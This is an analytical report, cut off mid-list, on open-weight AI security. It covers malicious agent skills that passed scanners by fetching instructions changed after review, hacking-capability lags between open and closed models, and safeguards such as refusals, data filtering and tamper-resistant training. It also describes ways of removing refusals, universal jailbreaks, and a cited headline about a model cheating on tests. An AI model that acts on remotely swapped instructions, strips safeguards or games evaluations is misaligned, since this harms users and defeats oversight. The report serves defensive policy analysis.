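A scanner cannot catch a change made after the scan. In June 2026 the security company AIR published a harmless fake AI agent skill to test the marketplaces. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, writes that it passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and reached 26,000 agents by AIR's own count. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked parts of this account against the public traces on GitHub and points out that AIR sells security products. The count is less convincing than the method. The skill told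 the agent to fetch further instructions from a web address, and AIR replaced what was at that address after the review. Daily scans of the skill's own files would not have helped, because those files never had to change.

Attackers have since got a harmful skill past the checks too. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign, again discovered by AIR, in which someone had been publishing fake "improved" versions of popular coding-agent skills since July. In late November, a marketplace still listed one with three security audits marked as passed. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* also reports the three passes.

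### Why removing the original isn't enough

PyPI could quickly stop the spread of LiteLLM's malicious versions because nearly everyone downloads the package from there. Three days later, attackers from the same campaign compromised the telnyx package, and PyPI quarantined it too. Skills are harder to contain because people copy them between repositories.

| Case in 2026 | Known extent | Time to detection | Removal and repair |
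|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, 24 March | More than 119,000 downloads | 1 hour 19 minutes | Quarantine after 2 hours 32 minutes; clean version on 30 March |
| telnyx, 27 March | Two malicious versions | 1 hour 45 minutes | Quarantine after 3 hours 42 minutes |
| ClawHavoc, January–February | Most of the 341 malicious skills in Koi's first audit | Not established | Registry removed or marked early skills; attackers' server still active over three months later |
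| Fake coding skills, from July | 487 public repositories | About four months until AIR's report | Original account gone; copies still public on 26 November |

Of the 487 repositories in the last case, 413 were forks, the copies that GitHub users make with a click. These were unaffected when the original account disappeared. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a similar problem after ClawHavoc. New skills still pointed to the attackers' old server months after researchers had exposed it.

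In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* covered a campaign in which attackers cloned useful skills and added malicious code later. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. The hosts removed the skills, but users still had to delete their own copies.

Stolen passwords create another delay. LiteLLM released a clean version after six days, but a company that had run a malicious one also had to replace every password and key on the affected machines. Otherwise the attackers could use them to return without malware. They could also use a stolen publishing key to compromise another package, which is how this campaign spread. By 27 March, CSA Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026) was advising organisations to check for several compromised projects.

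Repairing a model could take even longer. If someone found a backdoor in a popular base model, its users would have to work out which fine-tuned, merged and compressed models were derived from it, then test each one for the backdoor.

### More reports than maintainers can handle

Most flaws in shared software are ordinary mistakes, unlike the deliberate ones described so far. AI has made these mistakes much easier to find. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic uses its model Claude Mythos Preview to search widely used software for vulnerabilities. By 22 May 2026, the company had by its own count reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects, and to its knowledge the maintainers had patched 97, or about 6% (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

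Maintainers seem to give the serious reports priority. According to Anthropic's update, as quoted by longform.social, they had fixed 75 of the 530 bugs reported as high or critical severity, about 14%. The company was preparing to send another 827 reports. Several maintainers said they had very little capacity left, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. They were also dealing with many poor-quality bug reports that other people had generated with AI. A false report takes almost no effort to produce, but a maintainer still has to read it and try to reproduce the problem.

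The patch rate is easy to over-interpret because a tally taken on one day mixes reports that arrived last week with reports maintainers have had for much longer. Outsiders also have trouble checking the data. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, finds something "fishy" in the numbers and criticizes Anthropic for withholding the details. The security company VulnCheck examined the findings Anthropic had revealed and noticed that Anthropic's severity ratings often differed from the maintainers'. Developers had already patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Some of the reports were therefore less urgent than they looked, but someone still had to read them.

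Maintainers handle security reports on top of their other work. Xiong and Zhang counted 16,859 proposed code changes, more than 500 a day, and 11,211 new issues in OpenClaw's main repository in March 2026. OpenClaw was an extreme case at the height of its popularity, and most of these submissions had nothing to do with security, but maintainers can easily miss a serious report among so many.

The public databases are falling behind too. NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries. According to NIST, submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST processed a record of nearly 42,000 entries in 2025 but still could not keep up (MeriTalk, 2026). Harold Booth of NIST put the backlog at more than 30,000 entries (quoted in longform.social,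 2026), or roughly nine months of work at the 2025 pace.

NIST has therefore stopped trying to analyse every flaw. It now prioritises flaws that attackers are known to be using, and flaws in critical software or software used by the federal government. Other entries stay in the database without the extra details. Flaws in a small AI library with few government users could easily fall into this group, and a company that relies on NIST's product lists to find vulnerable software might then miss them.

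### Closed products use many of the same components

The surge in CVE entries affects closed software as well as open. According to Anthropic, Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into a recent release, Microsoft expects its patch counts to keep growing for some time, and Oracle is finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies pay staff to write patches, which may explain why the surge in reports is less of a crisis for them than for volunteer maintainers.

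Companies also build open components into their own products. FutureSearch uses LiteLLM in its research service to reach models from many providers, and it encountered the malware through a plugin in Cursor, a commercial editor. The fake skills of late 2026 targeted people who use Claude Code, which runs on a closed model. Either attack could have hit a business that used no open-weight models.

Even a large company's package can be compromised. On 19 May 2026, attackers uploaded three malicious versions of Microsoft's durabletask package to PyPI within 35 minutes, according to the security company Upwind (2026).

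Providers of closed services can replace a faulty component or a weak filter for every customer at once. But their customers usually can't see which components the service contains, so they depend on the provider to tell them about problems. Someone running open software can check the installed version of LiteLLM with a single command.

ClawHub's problems came more from its publishing rules than from the openness of OpenClaw's code. A registry could verify publishers' identities or delay new skills by a few days while keeping all the code public. A closed product with an equally permissive add-on store would be vulnerable to much the same attack.

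## How far do open models trail the closed frontier?

When a closed model can do something dangerous, its developer's controls help only until an open-weight model can do the same. The capability lag is the number of months between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. AISI calls this "preparation time" because defenders with access to the closed model can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar model without restrictions.

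Anthropic tried to use the lag this way in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), calls it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) from start to finish on its own. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. By late August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues say has strong abilities of the same kind. The selected defenders therefore had a head start of four to five months. Everyone else had to wait for patches from maintainers who already had more reports than they could handle.

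### The AI Security Institute's study

AISI's July 2026 study measures the lag by giving open and closed models the same tasks, finding the closed model whose results are closest to each open model's, and counting the months between the two releases.

The first test had 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as cryptography, attacking websites or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen were within reach of someone like a data analyst who knows little about security. Another 25 called for one to three years' experience, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek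 V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with twenty times the token limit, and the open models still matched the same closed ones.

The second test, which AISI calls "The Last Ones", was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Each model started with access to the network and had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model for hacking.

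AISI's headline figure of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 best. The four comes from the narrow tasks and the seven from the simulated network. V4 Pro was more than seven months behind on the network. AISI puts more weight on the narrow tasks because it has many of them and only a few simulated networks.

In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 trailed the closed frontier by six to ten months. The lag has probably shrunk since then, but the evidence is weak: the newer estimate is based on two models, its range overlaps the earlier one, and AISI had not published the earlier results.

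The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. The difference between Opus 4.6 ($15.17) and GLM-5.2 ($6.12) was smaller. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other hosts, so real bills may differ. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but that only helps if the model has some chance of finishing, and V4 Pro's runs on this network tended to end early.

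AISI's networks have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that does well there might fail against a competent security team. This matters more for judging how dangerous the models are than for measuring the lag, since open and closed models faced the same easy conditions. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made little effort to draw out their best performance, so the true lag could be a little shorter.

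### Kimi K3's wide gap in exploit writing

UK AISI and CAISI published a much less favorable comparison the same month. Their joint assessment of Kimi K3 used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test of 41 Chrome flaws that CAISI had also run on GLM-5.2. For each flaw, according to CAISI, the model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones, from early ones such as crashing Chrome's engine to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

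K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3's score came entirely from partial progress. It didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

K3 did better on The Last Ones, where it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the filters around the closed models to see their full ability, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance.

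### Why a short lag and a wide gap can both be true

AISI's study measures the gap in months, while the K3 assessment measures it in score. K3 came out in mid-July, so if it was four to seven months behind, it should have matched closed models from between mid-December and mid-March. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in April, with some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. K3 would have looked weak beside them even if it was only four months behind.

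CAISI found both patterns in GLM-5.2. Its overall hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, yet it scored only 21.4% on ExploitBench against 57.2% for Mythos Preview. (The joint assessment gave GLM-5.2 a slightly higher score, so differences of two or three points shouldn't be taken seriously.)

The gap in ability can even grow while the lag shrinks, if models are improving faster. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task models can finish with 80% reliability was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months.

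If open models are 8 months behind, the middle of AISI's range for 2025, and the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 8 months, closed models can handle tasks twice as long as open models can. If the lag falls to 5.5 months, the middle of the 2026 range, and the doubling time falls to 4.7 months, closed models can handle tasks 2^(5.5/4.7), or about 2.25, times as long. The gap in task length grows slightly even though the lag falls by almost a third. This assumes smooth growth, which is generous given what happened in April, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

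The measured lag also depends on the test. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both scores are near the ceiling, so the test can't show much of a lag. On a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%.

K3 may also have been particularly weak at writing exploits. A US official has accused Moonshot of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one from Anthropic, a method called distillation. The Decoder suggests that this would explain K3's uneven results, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and the copied outputs would contain few good examples of exploits. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and timing alone accounts for much of the gap.

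### Tests of later open models

A month after the K3 assessment, the open developer Z.ai had closed much of the gap in exploit writing. Its GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai measured this itself, and its set-up may have differed from CAISI's, but the score is close to the one CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Japan's AI Safety Institute later tested GLM-5.3 and also found that its exploit-writing ability had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

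Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see open competitors, so outside estimates of GLM-5.3's lag are useful. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines several hacking tests. When the company Irregular tested the model on 13 long attack scenarios, it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in a closed model about eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2.

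Some of these scores may overstate the models' abilities. In separate tests, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Remembering code from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. Irregular has seen this in closed models too. Because it inflates scores for both open and closed models, it's hard to say whether it makes the lag look longer or shorter.

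Results on real software are mixed. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on Firefox, but that similar attempts against Chrome failed.

The newest test, which AISI published in December, compares Moonshot's open Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models matched on three new simulated networks. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed a 23-step attack on a small company network, with antivirus software on every machine, in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, where the attacker starts outside with no password, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did, although their average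 performance was similar. There were too few attempts for these differences to mean much.

Faisal estimates the lag at about four and a half months, measured to K3.1 Pro's launch in October, when it was available only through Moonshot's own service. The lag is closer to five months if measured to November, when Moonshot published the weights.

Neither model could break into the third network, Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted route for an attacker. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two newer closed models had already broken into it in every completed run.

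| Open-weight model | Tester and test | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, 70 narrow tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined hacking tests | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, 70 narrow tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Barry, combined hacking tests | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | AISI, three new networks | About 4.5 months |

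All but one of these estimates come from government institutes, and they agree fairly well even though they use different tests. They don't show whether hacking ability spreads faster or slower than general ability. Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026, which is less than Barry's figure for hacking. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the opposite, with a lag of six months overall and four for hacking.

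### The lag and the pace of law

Suppose legislators respond to a new closed model with a rule that comes into force 18 months later. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, the model's new abilities will have been openly available for 11 to 14 months when the rule takes effect.

In the case of Mythos Preview, if a legislature had started work in April 2026, its rule would have taken effect in October 2027, 14 months after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. That would be too late for GLM-5.3, but the rule could still apply to later models.

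Eighteen months is only an example, and governments can move faster with voluntary arrangements. The White House has one to test certain closed frontier models for hacking risk, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says it reportedly does not cover open models so far. Legislators can also write a rule around a level of ability that open models haven't reached yet, but they would have to guess when open models will reach it.

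Past lags are a poor basis for that guess. In July AISI cautioned that its results couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the spring's jumps. GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro then made much of that progress, and AISI now expects open models to match today's closed frontier during 2027. That forecast is reasonable, but the lag depends partly on decisions that a few companies could make differently next time. Moonshot, for example, says it deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). AISI's December test didn't cover exploit writing, so K3.1 Pro may be further behind on that skill than on attacking networks.

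Closed companies also affect the measured lag, because it is counted from the date they release a model. If Anthropic or OpenAI kept a finished model private for three extra months, the lag would shrink by three months without any progress by open developers.

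## Which safeguards survive once weights are public?

Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new simulated networks. Anthropic still controls how people use Mythos 5, but Moonshot AI gave up most of its control over K3.1 Pro when it published the weights.

### What a developer loses on release

| Safeguard | On a closed service | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | The provider can identify customers and ban them | Lost for private copies; hosting firms can still do it |
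| Monitoring | The provider can look for signs of abuse | Lost for private copies; hosting firms can still do it |
| Input and output filters | The provider applies them to every request | Optional for whoever runs the model |
| Trained refusals | Users can try to talk their way past them | Users can remove them cheaply |
| Updates | Every customer gets the new version | Users can keep the old version |
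| Withdrawal | The provider can end all access | Existing copies keep working |

Filters are separate programs that screen what goes into a model and what comes out. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have released filters to go with their open models, and The Next Web reports that the French company Mistral has added one, Shieldstral, which checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A bank that runs an open model for its customers has good reason to install such a filter, but someone planning an attack will leave it out.

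Trained refusals are part of the weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets them, but users who don't want them can remove them. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) points to thousands of copies on Hugging Face whose makers stripped out the safeguards, including hundreds of copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer update or withdraw every copy. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

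### How much did GLM-5.2 refuse?

Some open models rarely refuse requests even before anyone removes their safeguards. The nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a series of tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve good or bad ends. According to The Next Web, the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

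The US government's results are slightly more favorable than SaferAI's. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with, which implies that it blocked some. It also seemed harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models. Much of the disagreement with SaferAI probably comes from the use of different questions. But CAISI tested only whether clever prompts could get past the safeguards, and it warns that people who host the model themselves can circumvent even safeguards that do well on such tests.

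TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks when UK AISI and CAISI tested it. UK AISI found much the same with other recent open models, though DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused.

Z.ai and Moonshot could have trained their models to refuse more requests. That would have stopped some casual misuse and helped companies that run the models in good faith, but it would not have stopped a determined user for long. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that are harder to remove.

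### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

In training-data filtering, the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject before training begins, because a model can't output a fact it never learned.

The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on the full dataset, and the others on versions with documents related to biological threats removed.

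Their filter worked in two stages. The first passed any document with fewer than two terms from a list of suspicious words, which cleared about 92% of the documents in the main training set. In the second, a small language model estimated how likely each remaining document was to be dangerous. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The researchers also tried discarding every document caught by the word list, including harmless ones.

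The researchers tested the models with a public set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice version, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions. When the researchers scored each possible answer separately instead of showing the model a list, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not seem to harm the models' general knowledge or common sense.

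O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The models still showed substantial resistance after up to 10,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the model's weights after it sees a batch of examples. That was more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of the rival methods but didn't undo the filtering. This matters to a company that adapts a model for its own use and doesn't want to make it dangerous by accident.

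Filtering and the evidence for it both have serious limits. A filtered model could still answer the questions when given a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might provide. Combining filtering with another defence helped, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages when both were used at once. The models were also much weaker than the leading open models of their size, and the tests covered factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack.

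Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing unwanted behaviour. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to trick into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that being rude or compliant takes no precise knowledge, while a scientific procedure depends on facts that appear in relatively few documents.

### Ten thousand steps can cost fifty dollars

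Later work has confirmed that filtering lasts longer than the alternatives, but has also made it look like a much weaker barrier. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs would cost about $50 in computing time for an attacker who already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model.

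The assumption about data matters a lot. O'Brien and colleagues think that good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars, and that truly dangerous data may be much harder to assemble. Their biology material came from a collection that also covers other subjects and cost more than $200,000 to make. If an attacker has to spend $20,000 on data and $50 on computing, a defence that lasts twice as many steps raises the total from $20,050 to $20,100. Developers can count steps to find out which of two defences is stronger, but the count is little help in judging whether either would stop anyone.

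For some models, the data filtered out of training is freely available. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn patterns in proteins much as chatbots learn patterns in text. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, leaving out proteins from viruses. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks involving viral proteins and barely changed their performance on other proteins. But most of the missing sequences are in public databases, and restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 even for the largest model.

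The cost rose steeply with model size, from a trivial amount for the smallest models. It could become an obstacle for a model hundreds of times larger, although nobody has shown this.

Filtering can be more precise than removing whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine, which they used as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model was also easier to train to refuse medical questions, which counters the concern that a model must understand a subject before it can learn to avoid it.

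But a large initial gap isn't necessarily hard to close. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much medical text a filtered model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. At about a billion parameters, a model trained with token filtering needed only about twice as much as one trained with document filtering.

Glarou and Jaggi's own method did much better. They removed medical documents from the main training data, then used some of them at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting medical text, much like ordinary training in reverse.

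| Method, model of about 1 billion parameters | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million tokens |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression made the model about 20 times harder to restore than document filtering did. The advantage was only threefold for the smallest model, so it may keep growing with model size. Still, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the text used to train the model, and an attacker with the right documents would need little time to train on them. When the model was tested on medical exam questions instead of on predicting medical articles, suppression's advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the test.

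Filtering is worth doing because it is inexpensive, does little damage, and makes misuse harder for people who lack data or skill. Nothing published so far suggests that it would stop a group that has both.

### Training a model to resist tampering

After a model's main training, developers can also train it further to suppress knowledge it already has, which is called "unlearning". Tamper-resistant training is meant to make that suppression survive later fine-tuning by others.

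Defences against hostile fine-tuning have been disappointing. When outside teams test them, the best last only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues, although researchers often report that their own defences survive thousands. The more durable defences tend to make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent.

Part of the gap exists because a team that invents a defence usually tests it against the attacks it had in mind. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that simpler, well-known attacks raised success rates against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to make such comparisons fairer by putting 21 open-weight models through the same nine kinds of tampering. A common test should make exaggerated claims easier to spot, though it won't make the defences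 stronger.

### Testing the worst version someone could make

Testing only the released version of a model will miss some of the danger if users can alter it. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI made and tested its own malicious versions. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment.

The researchers imagined a skilled adversary with a computing budget of at least a million dollars but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first made a version of the model that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in two dangerous fields: biology, using a web browser and specialist material, and hacking, using 264 practice challenges from security competitions.

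They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

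The extra hacking practice raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and the model could not complete any of the simulated networks without hints. It mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that doing so might add a little to the biological abilities already available in open models.

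The experiment also produced a discouraging result for filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but the researchers found no clear difference in biological ability between gpt-oss and o4-mini, which had no such reduction. This doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove all the relevant documents, because a model can still learn a great deal from half a dataset. But a developer's statement that it "filtered" its data is of little use without details of how much it removed.

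Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple. The comparison with other open models has the opposite bias, because OpenAI did not retrain DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models for harm. Retrained versions of those models may be more capable than the scores suggest, so gpt-oss may have given attackers even less new capability than it seemed to.

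The standard itself is a harder problem. If every developer asks only whether a new model is much more dangerous than the last one, a series of small steps could make a very dangerous model available without any single release failing the test. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend looking at absolute risk as well. Later results support the warning. gpt-oss completed none of OpenAI's networks unaided, but eleven months later Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. Although the networks were different, a reassuring result for one model is weak evidence about later ones.

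Other developers have not consistently followed OpenAI's example. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss and presented no comparable tests.

### Sixteen unsolved problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 technical problems that researchers would need to solve to manage open-weight models well.

| Area | Unsolved problems |
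|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter across languages, media and model sizes; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data |
| Tamper-resistant training | How to make unlearning last; how to give a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; how to stop it from using harmful information it looks up |
| Tampering tests | What a standard test should contain; which changes represent the worst case; which attacks and defences are worth testing; how to test thousands of models |
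| Staged release | Whether outsiders can reconstruct a withheld part of a model; how to run a divided model cheaply; whether special hardware or encryption can help |
| Tracing models | How to make identifying marks survive changes; how to work out a model's ancestry on a large scale; how to prove how a developer trained it |

Filtering is an especially awkward safeguard against hacking. A chatbot for office workers can do without detailed virology, but people want coding models to understand security flaws in order to fix them. Developers may even be trying to add the ability a filter would remove. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, letting it practise in controlled environments.

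The next large gap is that a model without knowledge of dangerous biology may still be able to use a textbook on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could find the same information with a search engine, so the model might add little. Human experts search better than novices, but Casper and colleagues know of no one who has tested whether expertise gives large models the same advantage on realistic tasks.

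Staged release gives the developer some temporary control. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks, during which it could have changed the model's safeguards or cancelled the release if its security partners had found something alarming. Z.ai lost that control when it published the weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

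A developer could keep control for longer by publishing most of a model and running the rest on its own servers. Every answer would then need repeated communication with those servers, which would be slow, and attackers might reconstruct the missing part. The developer could also publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs it has approved. Existing tools can handle tens of millions of parameters, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Users couldn't run either kind of model independently, so neither would really be open-weight.

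Developers can hide an identifying mark in a model's weights, which could help investigators trace misuse to that model but would not prevent it. Many current marks become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging or compression, which open developers routinely do for legitimate reasons.

### How little developers disclose

To see what developers say about this, Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards of ten popular open-weight model families released in 2025, choosing the most downloaded family from each of ten organisations.

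Six of the ten mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI, with gpt-oss, reported testing what happens when someone tampers with the model. None of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways of tracing the model. Among image and video models that people often use to make deepfakes, only the documents for FLUX and Wan mentioned any of the five kinds of safeguard.

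Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may have done work that it didn't describe, but an outsider can't tell an undisclosed safeguard from a missing one. The survey left out the separate filters that some developers published, because users can switch them off. It stops in October 2025, before Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for testing. Practice had still not improved everywhere by the following summer. The Next Web found that Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, even though the company helped produce Tse and colleagues' framework for managing this kind of model.

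### Closed safeguards fail too

Defenders of open models can fairly reply that closed models aren't secure either. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker with such a prompt may get as much help from a closed model as from an open one.

The provider can block a jailbreak once it learns of it, though how much this helps depends on how quickly it acts and how often people find new ones. If somebody discovers a jailbreak every 30 days and the provider takes five days to block each one, the model can be abused about 17% of the time. If a new jailbreak appears every week, that rises to about 71%, and a provider with hundreds to fix may never catch up. An open-weight model without working refusals can be abused 100% of the time for as long as anyone keeps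 a copy.

Even during those five days, the attacker is using the provider's computers, so the provider may notice the requests, ban the account and keep a record for the police. An attacker with a private copy can try the same request a thousand times without anyone knowing. The protection that hosting adds depends on how well the provider monitors requests.

Permanently losing safeguards does more damage in some fields than in others. An old model's knowledge of particular software flaws becomes less useful as people install patches, although the model may still be able to find new flaws. Knowledge of how to make a dangerous pathogen goes out of date much more slowly. The case for filtering before release, or for not releasing at all, is therefore stronger for biology than for hacking. Filtering is also easier in biology because fewer ordinary users would miss what the developer removes.

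## Does openness increase the risk of misuse?

Losing a model's safeguards matters if someone then uses the model to do harm they couldn't otherwise have done. The argument that openness increases misuse has five premises:

1. Publishing a model's weights gives more people access to it.
2. Some of those people intend harm.
3. The model gives them real help.
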